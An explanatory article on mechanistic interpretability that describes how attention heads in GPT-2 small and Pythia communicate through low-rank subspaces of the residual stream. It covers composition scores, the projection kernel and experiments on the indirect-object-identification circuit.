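# Subspaces and low-rank channels as the edges of transformer circuits

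## Heads, the residual stream and what an edge carries

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and an MLP layer (a small feed-forward network), which works on each token separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what such a network computes by examining its weights and internal activity. Much of their work is finding circuits. A circuit is a small part of the network, drawn as a graph, that is responsible for one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Its nodes are usually whole attention heads and whole MLP layers, and an edge from one to another means that the later component uses something the earlier one produced.

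Such an edge doesn't specify which part of one attention head's output influences another head. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which researchers have tested most of these ideas, a head's output is a list of 768 numbers. The later head may respond to all of it or to a single direction in it. Several research groups have proposed that an edge should instead represent a small subspace that one component writes to and a later one reads from.

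### The residual stream and the two matrices of a head

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer. At every token position the model keeps a running vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream. It starts as the embedding of the token and its position. Every component then reads the stream and adds its output to it; to write to the stream just means to add a vector, as *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) defines it. At any depth the stream is therefore a plain sum:

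x = embedding + outputs of all earlier heads + outputs of all earlier MLP layers

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) extends this sum to the model's logits, the raw scores for each possible next token, so every component adds its own term to every score. Because each head's output remains a separate term in the sum, an edge can connect a head in layer 3 directly to a head in layer 9, and an experimenter can replace the layer 3 head's term while leaving the others unchanged.

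An attention head has four weight matrices. Q, K and V (query, key and value) each turn a 768-dimensional vector into a 64-dimensional one, and O (output) turns 64 dimensions back into 768. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, multiply them in pairs, which separates the two jobs of a head. The QK matrix, Qᵀ·K, sets how strongly the token at position i attends to the token at position j:

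score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ · QK · xⱼ / 8

The 8 is the square root of the head dimension, 64. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights A(i, j) that add up to one. The OV matrix, O·V, then sets what the head moves from the tokens it attends to:

o(i) = sum over j of A(i, j) · OV · xⱼ

Both products are 768 by 768 matrices, but their rank is 64 because each one maps its input through a 64-dimensional space.

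An earlier head can feed a later head's query, key or value input, which Elhage and colleagues call query, key and value composition. Changing the query or key changes where the later head attends, while changing the value changes what information it moves from there. In value composition, the product of the two heads' OV matrices is the OV matrix of a "virtual" head that applies both in sequence. Query and key composition have no such reduction. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) gives examples from GPT-2 small, where head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0) feeds the value input of head 7.9, which feeds the query input of head 9.9.

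Edges of this kind stay at one token position, and information moves between positions inside the attention head. A graph that distinguishes positions must also include edges for that movement. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) represents it with separate edges for the query, key and value vectors at each position.

Before a component reads the stream, layer normalisation centres the vector and rescales it to a standard length. Ferrando and colleagues note that this step is linear (plus a constant) if the scale is treated as fixed, and that its weights can then be merged into the matrices that follow. Most of the algebra in this literature relies on this. But the scale depends on the whole stream, so a change in one direction slightly alters how strongly a component reads all the others.

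### Rank-1 terms and projections

Two pieces of linear algebra make it possible to talk about part of an output. The first is singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites any matrix as a sum of very simple ones. For an OV matrix in GPT-2 small:

OV = s₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s₆₄·u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

Each s is a positive number, a singular value. The vectors v all have length one and stand at right angles to each other, and so do the vectors u. To see what a single term does, apply it to a stream vector x. It takes the dot product v₁·x, which measures how far x points along v₁, multiplies that by s₁, and writes the result along u₁. If v₁·x is 2 and s₁ is 3, the term adds 6·u₁ to the head's output. Nothing in the text can make it write in any other direction; only the size and the sign vary. So every rank-1 term pairs one read direction with one write direction, and the head is the sum of 64 such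 pairs. (Merullo and colleagues multiply from the other side, so in their paper the right singular vector is the one a head writes along.)

For a QK matrix, the same formula turns the attention score into a sum of products (uₖ·xᵢ)(vₖ·xⱼ), each weighted by its singular value. Both directions are read directions here, with uₖ applied to the query token and vₖ to the key token. A term contributes only if both tokens have a nonzero component along their respective directions.

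It takes experiments to show whether a head's 64 pairs mean anything, and whether the model uses them one at a time. The fact that the head splits cleanly into pairs isn't evidence of either, because every matrix has an SVD, even one full of random numbers.

The other tool is projection. Directions b₁ to bₖ, each of length one and at right angles to the others, span a k-dimensional subspace. The matrix P = b₁b₁ᵀ + … + bₖbₖᵀ projects onto this subspace. P·o is the part of the vector o that lies inside it, and (I − P)·o is the rest, where I is the identity matrix. With one direction, P·o is (b₁·o)·b₁. When an earlier component writes into such a subspace and a later one reads from it, the subspace is a channel, and the projection P·o on a particular prompt is the signal in that channel.

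### Component circuits, and the IOI task as an example

In a component circuit, each edge carries a component's whole output. Most recent work gives every head three receiving points, for its query, key and value. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so it has 432 of these, plus one for each of its 12 MLP layers and one for the final output. Each receiving point can read from the embedding and every earlier component. A direct count gives 32,491 possible edges, consistent with the order of 10⁴ given in *Beyond Patching* (2026). Finding a circuit means choosing the few edges to keep.

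Nearly everyone uses an example from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences that mention two names and then repeat one. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one. It averages 3.56 for the intact model, which gives the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

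Ablation tests whether a head matters by removing its contribution and measuring how the score changes. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set a head's output to zero, probably because later components rely on its average output as if it were a constant. They instead replaced the output with its mean over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. This keeps the information about the sentence's grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice.

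Patching, called an interchange intervention in the literature on causal models, replaces an activation with its value on another input rather than with an average. The experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt and a counterfactual one, stores the activations, and then reruns the model on one prompt with an activation swapped in from the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that putting a counterfactual value into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, while putting a clean value into a counterfactual run tests whether it is sufficient.

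Replacing a head's output in the residual stream changes the input to every later component that reads it, so this tests a node rather than an edge. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to test edges. They rerun the model on the original sentence with the sending head set to its counterfactual output and all other heads held at their original values, and record the receiving head's resulting query, key or value. They then run the original sentence once more, inserting only that recorded vector and recomputing everything after it. The first of these runs also recomputes the MLP layers between the two heads, so the effect can also travel through those layers. The edge effect in *AtP* (2024) is narrower because it holds everything between sender and receiver fixed, so the change travels only along the residual stream.

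Working backwards from the logits in this way, Wang and colleagues arrived at a circuit of 26 heads. Its core is a chain of heads with three roles:

| Role | Heads in GPT-2 small | Active at | Attends to | Feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | value input of the inhibition heads |
| Inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token | second "John" | query input of the mover heads |
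| Mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | "Mary" | the logits |

The duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. The inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the mover heads' attention to "John", so the mover heads copy the other name. The circuit also includes induction heads, which detect the repetition by another route; heads that make the right answer less likely; and eight backup heads that copy the name when the mover heads are removed.

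The standard test of a circuit is faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model when everything outside it is ablated. On IOI, the circuit's 26 heads reach 87% of the full model's logit difference. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) instead compare the full output distributions by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree.

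The 87% figure should be read with some caution. Wang and colleagues removed heads, not edges, and left all MLP layers in place, so every connection among the surviving heads stayed intact. A smaller version of the circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the answer, came even closer to the full model's score. A search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit's and the model's scores differ by 3.09, almost as large as the whole effect. Makou and colleagues later measured how much this looser kind of test can overstate a circuit's accuracy. On a copying task in Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, keeping all outgoing edges of the chosen components, instead of only the chosen edges, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

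Wang and colleagues also found that the edge from the inhibition heads to the mover heads carries at least two things. One signal depends on which name is the repeated one, and the other on where it first occurred. To separate them they built sentences in which one was altered and the other kept, and patched in the inhibition heads' outputs from those. With both signals intact the logit difference was 3.55. It fell to 2.45 with a random name signal, and to −0.99 with the position signal reversed, at which point the model preferred the wrong name. Write S_pos and S_name for the two signals, with 1 for original and −1 for reversed (and 0 for a random name). Then the results fit

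logit difference ≈ 2.31·S_pos + 0.99·S_name

with a mean error of 7% of the baseline. So position matters more than twice as much as the name, yet in a component circuit both travel along one undivided edge. The method could pull them apart only because the experimenters had guessed what the signals were and could write sentences to match. It does not show where in the 768 dimensions each of them lies.

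A more general reason to look below the level of components is that component circuits may not be very specific to their tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. With their main attribution method, removing a task's own component circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. Circuits made of single MLP neurons were much more specific but had little overlap from one example to the next. The neurons common to a task typically made up about 4% of an example's circuit, compared with 88.6% for components. Units between neurons and components might be both specific to a task and consistent across its examples, but Li and Subramani report preliminary signs that circuits of learned features, one such unit, are not.

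### Cutting an edge down to a subspace

Bhaskar and colleagues write the choice of edges as a formula that needs only a small change to describe a subspace. Let o be the sender's output and õ its output on the counterfactual prompt. They give every edge a number z, and the receiver gets

z·o + (1 − z)·õ

in place of o. During the search z can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so that gradient descent can adjust it; at the end it is rounded to one or the other. With z = 1 the edge is in the circuit. With z = 0 the receiver gets the counterfactual output, and the edge is out.

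A subspace edge has a projection P where the component edge has a number:

P·o + (I − P)·õ

The receiver gets the clean output o inside the subspace and the counterfactual output õ everywhere else. If P is the identity matrix, the receiver gets all of o, as it does with a component edge. If P is zero, it gets only õ, and the edge is removed. Every other projection falls between these two cases, and a component circuit cannot represent it. With zero ablation, õ is zero, so the receiver gets P·o. With mean ablation, õ is the average output.

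Rearranging the formula makes it easier to see what the edge transmits:

õ + P·(o − õ)

The receiver starts from the counterfactual output, and the edge adds back only the part of the difference between the two runs that lies in the subspace. If both prompts produce the same signal there, the edge transmits nothing, however important the subspace may be for other texts, so the measured effect depends on the choice of counterfactual. It also depends on the receiver's weights. At a value input, the effect is V·P·(o − õ), up to the layer-normalisation scale, and this is zero if V does not read from the subspace.

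The edit applies to only one receiver. Head 3.0 may feed several later heads, and each of those edges has its own P, so the model no longer has a single residual stream that all components share. Bhaskar and colleagues have the same problem with their z, and they solve it by keeping all earlier outputs in a list and assembling a separate input for each receiver, which takes extra memory. In a whole circuit, o is the output that the sender computes from its own input, which edits on earlier edges have already changed, so o no longer exactly matches the clean output.

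In GPT-2 small, a head's output always lies in the 64 dimensions that its O matrix can reach, so projecting the output onto those dimensions changes nothing. Every edge that leaves a head is therefore a subspace edge of at most 64 dimensions. Edges into a head have the same limit, up to the normalisation scale, because the Q, K and V matrices each read only 64 dimensions. An MLP layer has no such bottleneck and can write in all 768. A claim about a low-rank channel between heads is informative when the rank is far below 64. Merullo and colleagues, for instance, report channels of one or two dimensions between certain heads of the IOI circuit.

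The formula does not specify how to choose P. One can take its directions from the SVD of a weight matrix, select them using a single prompt, or learn P by gradient descent.

### The 2021 proposal

The idea is older than any of these methods. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues described the residual stream as a channel that all layers communicate through and that does no processing itself. They proposed that different pairs of layers can use different subspaces of the stream. In their account, a head reads from the subspaces that Q, K and V determine and writes to the one that O determines. These subspaces are small compared with the stream, so two heads can easily use subspaces that don't overlap. Whatever a head writes into a subspace stays there until another component removes it.

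Edges are described as subspaces rather than as sets of the 768 coordinates because the stream has no privileged basis. If the stream and all the matrices that read from it and write to it were rotated in the same way, the model would behave exactly as before. The individual coordinates therefore have no fixed meaning, but the relation between what one matrix writes and what another reads survives the rotation. Elhage and colleagues call the product of the two matrices "virtual weights". For the value input of a later head, this product is V of that head times O of the earlier one, a 64 by 64 matrix that links the two heads directly, however many layers lie between them.

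Elhage and colleagues also had a reason to think a head is often too big a unit. A head has one attention pattern and, in GPT-2 small, 64 dimensions in which to copy information. Passing on whether the text is in the past or present tense would need only a small part of the edge.

Elhage and colleagues recognized that the residual stream has too few dimensions to give every component a separate subspace. Twelve heads of 64 dimensions are enough to fill GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, but the model has 144 heads, and each of its MLP layers has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Most subspaces must therefore overlap with others. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear space by writing the negative of what they read, but this can only reduce the overlap. A channel in a real model is therefore likely to be a direction along which one component writes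 much more strongly than the others, rather than one that it alone uses.

The evidence in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" came mostly from the weights of small models. The paper used a composition score, a single number computed from two heads' weight matrices, to measure how much of one head's output the other reads. In a two-layer model without MLP layers, the score singled out the link between a head that attends to the previous token and the induction heads that depend on it. A bug in the code had distorted the published diagram, and the corrected version kept this link but showed more composition elsewhere. Both versions scored whole heads, so they could show that two heads were connected but not which of the 64 dimensions carried the connection.

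## Finding channels in the weights alone

A composition score needs only two weight matrices, so a researcher can compute it for every pair of heads without running the model on any text. Let W1 be a matrix of the earlier head and W2 one of the later head. Merullo and colleagues write the score as

CS(W1, W2) = ‖W1·W2‖ / (‖W1‖ · ‖W2‖)

The double bars mean the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The product has a large norm if the later head reads the directions that the earlier head writes. Dividing by the norms of the two matrices removes the effect of their overall size and keeps the score between 0 and 1.

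The order of the product is a matter of convention. The earlier matrix comes first here because Merullo and colleagues treat stream vectors as rows. With column vectors, as in OV·x, it stands on the right, which is the order in a forum post on the score, *formalizing composition*. The products are then:

| Link | Later head's matrix × earlier head's matrix |
|---|---|
| Query composition | QKᵀ · OV |
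| Key composition | QK · OV |
| Value composition | OV · OV |

The first row has a transpose because the query token enters the QK matrix from the left. Multiplying the matrices in the wrong order measures how much the earlier head reads of what the later head writes, but information cannot flow from the later head to the earlier one.

### Why the score of a whole head is noisy

Merullo and colleagues first tried the score on heads in GPT-2 small already shown to interact in the IOI circuit, such as duplicate-token head 3.0 and inhibition head 7.9. These pairs didn't reliably score higher than a pairing with a random head.

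Singular value decomposition helps to explain this. Suppose the earlier matrix writes along directions u₁ to u₆₄ with singular values s₁ to s₆₄, and the later one reads along v₁ to v₆₄ with singular values t₁ to t₆₄. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, show that the score then satisfies

CS² = Σ tᵢ²·sⱼ²·(vᵢ·uⱼ)² / (Σ tᵢ² · Σ sⱼ²)

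where the sum in the numerator runs over all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of a read direction and a write direction. So the squared score is a weighted average of 4,096 squared dot products, and pairs with large singular values get most of the weight. A channel of one or two dimensions affects very few of them.

An idealised example gives a sense of the sizes. Take two heads in a 768-dimensional stream, each with 64 equal singular values. If the heads are unrelated, each squared dot product averages 1/768, and the score is √(1/768), or about 0.036. Now let them share exactly one direction. One squared dot product becomes 1. The 126 others that involve the shared direction become 0, because each head's directions stand at right angles to each other. The remaining 3,969 average 1/767. The score is

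√((1 + 3969/767) / 4096) ≈ 0.039

A perfect one-dimensional connection has raised the score from 0.036 to 0.039.

Dilution is only part of the explanation. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive how much the overlap between random subspaces varies, and their formula implies a standard deviation of only about 0.0004 for the score in this example. Even 0.039 would stand out clearly if real heads were like the idealised ones, but real heads have unequal singular values. If the shared direction has a third of the typical singular value in both heads, its weight in the average falls by a factor of 81, and it has almost no effect on the score. Meanwhile, a partial overlap between two strong directions can raise the score a lot without meaning much.

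Yamagiwa and colleagues found further sources of distortion in GPT-2 small. The norms of QK matrices are large in the first layer and shrink with depth, while those of OV matrices grow. For value composition, pairs with larger norms tend to get lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.386), although dividing by the norms should have removed the effect of size. A standard clean-up of the weights also changes the scores substantially, even though it leaves the model's output unchanged. The Frobenius norm weights every input direction equally, but the vectors in a real residual stream are heavily concentrated in some directions.

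### Scoring one rank-1 term at a time

Merullo and colleagues keep the formula but replace the earlier head's matrix with a single one of its rank-1 terms. With column vectors, such a term is s·u·vᵀ. Its product with the later matrix has norm s·‖W2·u‖, and its own norm is s, so the score is

CS = s·‖W2·u‖ / (s·‖W2‖) = ‖W2·u‖ / ‖W2‖

In the example, the later matrix has 64 equal singular values t, so its norm is 8t. The term that writes along the shared direction has ‖W2·u‖ = t, so it scores 1/8, or 0.125. The other 63 terms score about 0.036. The connection added less than a tenth to the whole-matrix score, but here it makes one term score more than three times as high as the others. The researcher can also see from that term which direction to examine.

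The score doesn't depend on the singular value s, which cancels, or on the read direction v. A high score therefore means that the later head is well placed to read whatever the term writes, but it doesn't mean that the channel is strongly used. How strongly the channel is used depends on s, on how large the stream's component along v is for a given text, and on where the earlier head attends.

The later head's singular values do not cancel, so a matrix dominated by a few strong read directions can produce scores far above 0.125. Scores for different receiving heads therefore aren't directly comparable. The safest comparison is among the 64 terms of one sending head with the receiver fixed, because all 64 then have the same denominator. One can also cut the later matrix down to a single term, in which case both singular values cancel and the score is the size of the dot product between the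 write direction and the read direction.

### Recovering the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Merullo and colleagues number each head's terms from zero in order of singular value, so 8.6.2 is term 2 of head 8.6. They scored each term of the four inhibition heads against the QK matrix of mover head 9.9. Term 8.6.2 scored well above the whole head and five standard deviations above the mean of the head's 64 terms. This is a strong outlier, since the maximum possible for 64 values is about eight standard deviations. The other inhibition heads also have one dominant term each. Zeroing these terms usually weakens the mover head's preference for the right name, which is evidence from outside the weights that the channels matter.

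Merullo and colleagues examined the value link from head 3.0 to head 7.9 by scoring the terms of 3.0 against a single term of 7.9, labeled 7.9.6. Two terms stood out, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2. The researchers then ran the model on long strings of random tokens with some duplicates inserted. The directions of these two terms separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well, as expected if they form a channel that carries information about duplicates.

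Key composition gave a different result. Merullo and colleagues tested previous-token head 4.11 with induction head 5.5 and saw no outlier among the terms of 4.11. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) breaks the work of such a pair into steps. The earlier head attends to the previous token and copies its value into the current position. The later head takes its key from that copy, matches it against its own query, and copies what it finds to the output. One plausible reason for the missing outlier is that the later head needs the identity of the previous token, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, which would be hard to fit into one or two dimensions. An inhibition head only has to pass on something much simpler. Only one pair was tested, so it's too early to say that key composition in general uses wide channels.

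These tests all began with pairs of heads that were known to interact. Merullo and colleagues also tried to recover the circuit from less prior information, starting with the single term 7.9.6. They scored earlier heads by how much each writes along the term's read direction, and later heads by how much each reads along its write direction. Many high-scoring heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. The circuit's heads were much harder to pick out when the scores used the whole matrix of head 7.9 instead of the single term.

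Merullo and colleagues describe the result as almost the full IOI circuit in one place and as a large chunk of it in another. They judged it by looking at the plots and gave no threshold or error rate, so it's unclear how many false edges someone who didn't already know the circuit would accept. They also chose 7.9.6 because they knew that 7.9 is an inhibition head. They showed that one known term can lead to much of the rest of a circuit, but they didn't find a circuit from scratch.

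### Pythia-160M and a new candidate in GPT-2

To see whether the pattern is specific to GPT-2, Merullo and colleagues examined Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. They first used path patching on the IOI task and found one inhibition head, 6.6, which acts on mover head 9.5. A single term, 6.6.2, dominates its inhibition signal. In the weights, induction head 4.11 composes strongly with this term through the inhibition head's value input, which suggests where the inhibition head gets its information.

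Pythia's developers released checkpoints from throughout training, so Merullo and colleagues could also study how the channel formed. They took pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of the two names and projected the activations at each checkpoint onto the finished 6.6.2 direction to track how well it separated the two orders. Adding the finished term to the head at earlier checkpoints strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition. The direction therefore has a causal role in Pythia too, though the evidence covers only one head and one task.

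The more ambitious use of the score is to find connections that nobody has described. For every GPT-2 head before layer 9, Merullo and colleagues took the term that scores highest with the QK matrix of mover head 9.9. Four of these terms belonged to heads that earlier circuit work had not linked to copying: 6.1.1, 6.2.5, 6.7.3 and 8.3.0. Term 8.3.0 had the highest score of all, above even the terms from the inhibition heads.

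They then had to run the model to learn what head 8.3 does. In ordinary web text, it often attends to a word that could plausibly come next. To test this, they built 84 pairs of short contexts in which a noun did or didn't suit a later verb, such as "I see the pork. I am eating" and the same sentence with "drinking". Head 8.3 gave the noun about 35% of its attention when it suited the verb and about 5% when it did not. It isn't a mover head itself. When they decoded its output into words, the top word was never the one it had attended to, while for head 9.9 it always was. Nor does it seem to be an inhibition head, since removing 8.3.0 lowered the inhibition score on IOI by less than 0.01. (The inhibition score is head 9.9's attention to the right name minus its attention to the repeated one.)

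This suggested that 8.3 signals to the mover head which words in the context are relevant. Merullo and colleagues tested this by adding the write direction of 8.3.0, multiplied by −1000, to the residual stream. On average, head 9.9's attention to the word that 8.3 had attended to rose from 9% to 12%, but the effect varied from example to example. The test itself may partly explain this weak and inconsistent result, because in a phrase like "the corridor", head 8.3 attends to "corridor", while a head that copies the phrase has to start with "the". Although the highest score in the search led to head 8.3, Merullo and colleagues treat its function as unresolved.

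### Comparing the subspaces of two heads

Yamagiwa and colleagues take a different approach to the noise. They keep the whole head but discard all of its singular values. Let P be the projection onto the 64-dimensional subspace that the earlier head's O matrix can write, and P′ the projection onto the subspace that the later head's Q, K or V matrix reads. Their measure, the projection kernel, is

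PK = trace(P·P′)

The trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, here equals the sum of the squared cosines of the 64 principal angles between the two subspaces. The first principal angle is between the best-aligned pair of directions, one from each subspace. The second is between the best-aligned pair at right angles to those, and so on. The kernel ranges from 0 for subspaces at right angles to 64 for identical ones. If two subspaces share k directions and their other directions are all at right angles, the kernel is k. Two random subspaces of this size in GPT-2 small would give 64²/768, or about 5.33.

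The kernel PK equals (64·CS)², where CS is the composition score computed from the two projections instead of the weights. In the idealised example, the heads with one shared direction have a kernel of about 6.17.

Across pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures have rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. The measures largely agree on which heads are weakly connected, but disagree about the strongest connections, which are the ones needed to find circuits.

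To find out which is better, Yamagiwa and colleagues used 36 of the 144 heads that have known roles of the kind found in the IOI circuit. They ranked all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head and measured how well the known heads were concentrated near the top. They summarised this with the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. They did the same in two other models, using labels from other work:

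| Model | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.395 | 0.265 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.268 | 0.141 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.251 | 0.190 |

These are averages over query, key and value links. A quarter of the heads in GPT-2 small have a label, so a random ranking would get roughly 0.25 for that model, and the whole-matrix composition score does hardly better. The kernel does better but is still far from reliable, and two general-purpose similarity measures beat it for value links in GPT-2 small. The test is also generous, because a ranking gets credit for placing labelled heads near the top even if the two heads in a pair don't interact.

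The kernel nevertheless gives some of its highest scores to expected links, including the query link from inhibition head 8.10 to mover head 9.6 and key links from previous-token heads, such as 4.11, to induction heads. The high score for 4.11 fits with its missing outlier, because a connection spread over many dimensions would show up in a sum over 64 angles without making any single term stand out.

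The kernel can miss a narrow channel. The value link from 3.0 to 7.9, which Merullo and colleagues traced to two terms, isn't among the kernel's top 20 value links. One or two shared dimensions add at most about 2 to a kernel score that is already above 5 by chance, and many other pairs overlap more than that. A search that uses only the kernel would probably miss the low-rank channels that make subspace edges interesting, while a search for outlying rank-1 terms would miss the broad channels.

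Using the kernel, Yamagiwa and colleagues also found that head 4.7 of GPT-2 small repeatedly appeared as a hub, reading from the subspaces that many earlier heads write to and writing to those that many later heads read. They guessed that it relays information at a single position, and when they ran the model, they found that it does attend mostly to its own token. They had roughly identified the head's function from its connections. It is unclear whether the model needs this relay, because the residual stream already carries earlier outputs forward.

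### What a score computed from weights leaves out

The rank-1 scores for query and key composition need a fixed QK matrix. GPT-2 has one because it adds position information to the token embeddings at the start. Many newer models instead use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The rotation comes between Q and K in the product, so the QK matrix changes with the distance between the two tokens. Pythia also uses rotary embeddings, so the finding that 6.6.2 dominates in Pythia probably relies on the inhibition signal measured on prompts. The value link from 4.11 can still be scored as usual.

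Merullo and colleagues suggest scoring against the Q and K matrices separately but didn't try it. The projection kernel does essentially this. It can be applied to Qwen2, another rotary model, because the rotation happens after Q has read the stream and so doesn't change which subspace Q reads. However, the kernel doesn't measure whether a query and a key will match at a particular distance. A method that traces one prompt can include the rotation, since both positions are known. In Qwen2, several heads also share the same key and value weights. This produces ties in the scores that Yamagiwa and colleagues use to find hubs, so they left Qwen2 out of that analysis.

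These scores cover only the direct path from one head to another. If an MLP layer reads what one head writes and writes a transformed version in a different direction for a later head to use, the scores for those two heads would not reflect that connection. The scores also leave out the scale in layer normalisation, which shrinks the signal in a channel when other components write a lot into the residual stream.

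The input matters most of all. A correct account of one term in a head's weights can still give the wrong prediction for the head as a whole. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example from the first attention layer, where there are no earlier heads to account for. It uses the weights to predict how attention depends on position, then measures attention from position 500 on web text. Head 7 attended to the nearest tokens, much as predicted, but head 1 attended mostly to its own token. The weights explain why head 1 differed. The part of its score that depends on which tokens are compared ranges from about −50 to 100, which overwhelmed the part that depends only on position, which ranges from about −40 to 0.

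One remedy is to run the model on the strongest candidates, as *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) does for pairs of query and key units within single heads of GPT-2. These units come from a sparse reconstruction of the weights instead of an SVD. The procedure tested the five pairs with the strongest static scores in each of the 144 heads on three prompts, for a total of 2,160 evaluations. The clearest response came from a pair in head 9.3 on the prompt "When Mary gave John the book, he thanked". This pair lowers the attention score of the first word and raises the scores of most later ones. Intervening on it moved attention sharply toward the first word, changing one attention weight by as much as 0.775. The effect is large, but it is the best of 2,160 results and concerns only what one head attends to. The experiment did not test a channel between two heads.

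## What the inhibition channel in GPT-2 carries

In each of GPT-2 small's four inhibition heads, one rank-1 term stands out by its composition score: 7.3.1, 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.10.1. Merullo and colleagues ran two tests of whether these terms form a channel to mover head 9.9. If they do, removing them should make that head attend more to the wrong name, and changing the signal in them should change which name it attends to less.

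They measured the effect with the inhibition score. In the example with Mary and John, this is head 9.9's attention from the last token to "Mary", minus its attention to the first "John":

inhibition score = A(last token, "Mary") − A(last token, first "John")

Attention weights add up to one, so the score lies between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means the head attends only to the right name, 0 means it attends to both equally, and a negative score means it attends more to the wrong one. The unmodified model averages about 0.7. The score covers only one of the three mover heads, although Merullo and colleagues found that the choice of head made little difference. It also measures only where the head attends, so a lower score doesn't always mean a different answer.

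### Removing terms and keeping terms

In the first test, Merullo and colleagues edited the weights by setting one singular value of a head's OV matrix to zero, which deletes that rank-1 term and leaves the other 63 unchanged. They then split the edited product back into an O and a V matrix and ran the model on IOI prompts.

Deleting the term that composes best with head 9.9 generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, which would take a score of 0.7 to between 0.60 and 0.65. The drop is small partly because each edit affects one head and leaves the other three inhibition heads intact. Deleting the term in head 7.3 had little effect, although its composition score had stood out like the others.

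A harsher test keeps one term in each inhibition head and deletes the rest:

| Terms kept in each inhibition head | Average inhibition score |
|---|---|
| All 64 | about 0.7 |
| The term chosen for its link to head 9.9 | about 0.3 |
| The term with the largest singular value | 0.04 |

Four of the 256 terms therefore preserve a little over 40% of the score. That is a lot for such a small part of the weights, but more than half of the effect depends on the other 252 terms.

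The last row shows that a term's singular value alone is not enough to tell whether the term carries inhibition. A large singular value means that a head writes strongly along some direction when its input points the right way. It doesn't show whether the input points that way on IOI prompts, or whether head 9.9 reads the result. None of the four chosen terms has the largest singular value in its head, and 7.9.6 is only seventh in its own. Keeping only the largest term in each of these heads would remove nearly all of the inhibition.

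### Moving along one direction

On any prompt, the signal of a rank-1 term is a single number. Merullo and colleagues tested what this number means by setting it themselves. They replaced an inhibition head's output with α·w, where w is the unit-length write direction of the chosen term and α is a number between −200 and 200. The head's output then no longer depended on anything it had read from the prompt.

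They used 200 IOI prompts. In 100 of them the right name came first, as in "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", and in the other 100 the repeated name came first. For term 8.10.1 the results were:

| Value of α | Repeated name first | Right name first | Name that head 9.9 avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Score rises | Score falls | The first |
| Positive | Score falls | Score rises | The second |

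(Which sign goes with which name is arbitrary, because an SVD allows both vectors of a term to be reversed together.)

The score moved in opposite ways in the two sets of prompts, so the direction selects the first or the second name, whatever that name is and whether or not it is the right answer. A signal meaning "avoid the repeated name" would have moved the score the same way in both sets. Setting the output along control directions, such as those of terms 8.0.0 and 8.3.0, did not have this effect. On unedited prompts, the signals in the inhibition terms are also positive or negative depending on which of the two names the model should avoid, so the switch between names is less likely to be an artefact of forcing unusually large values into the stream.

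The formula for attention scores shows what else has to be true for this to work. Ignoring the layers in between and the layer-normalisation scale, adding α·w at the last token changes head 9.9's score for token j by

α·kⱼ / 8, where kⱼ = wᵀ · QK · xⱼ

The gap between the two names therefore changes by α·(k₁ − k₂)/8. The matrix and w are fixed, so the model can favour one position over the other only if the stream at the two names already contains information about their order. The inhibition head supplies a pointer, and the keys at the names supply the labels it points to. Merullo and colleagues draw the same conclusion and compare it with earlier evidence that language models track items in a context by binding them to something like an index.

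They also tested the earlier link, from duplicate-token head 3.0 to the inhibition heads. They took points along a diagonal in the plane of terms 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 and added them to the residual stream at one of the two names, just before the inhibition heads. This changed which name head 9.9 avoided. Other terms of the same head did not have this effect. In the ordinary IOI circuit, head 3.0 writes its signal at the second "John", so this experiment puts the signal somewhere it doesn't normally appear. The result shows that later heads respond to the plane, but it is weaker evidence about how they use it on the task.

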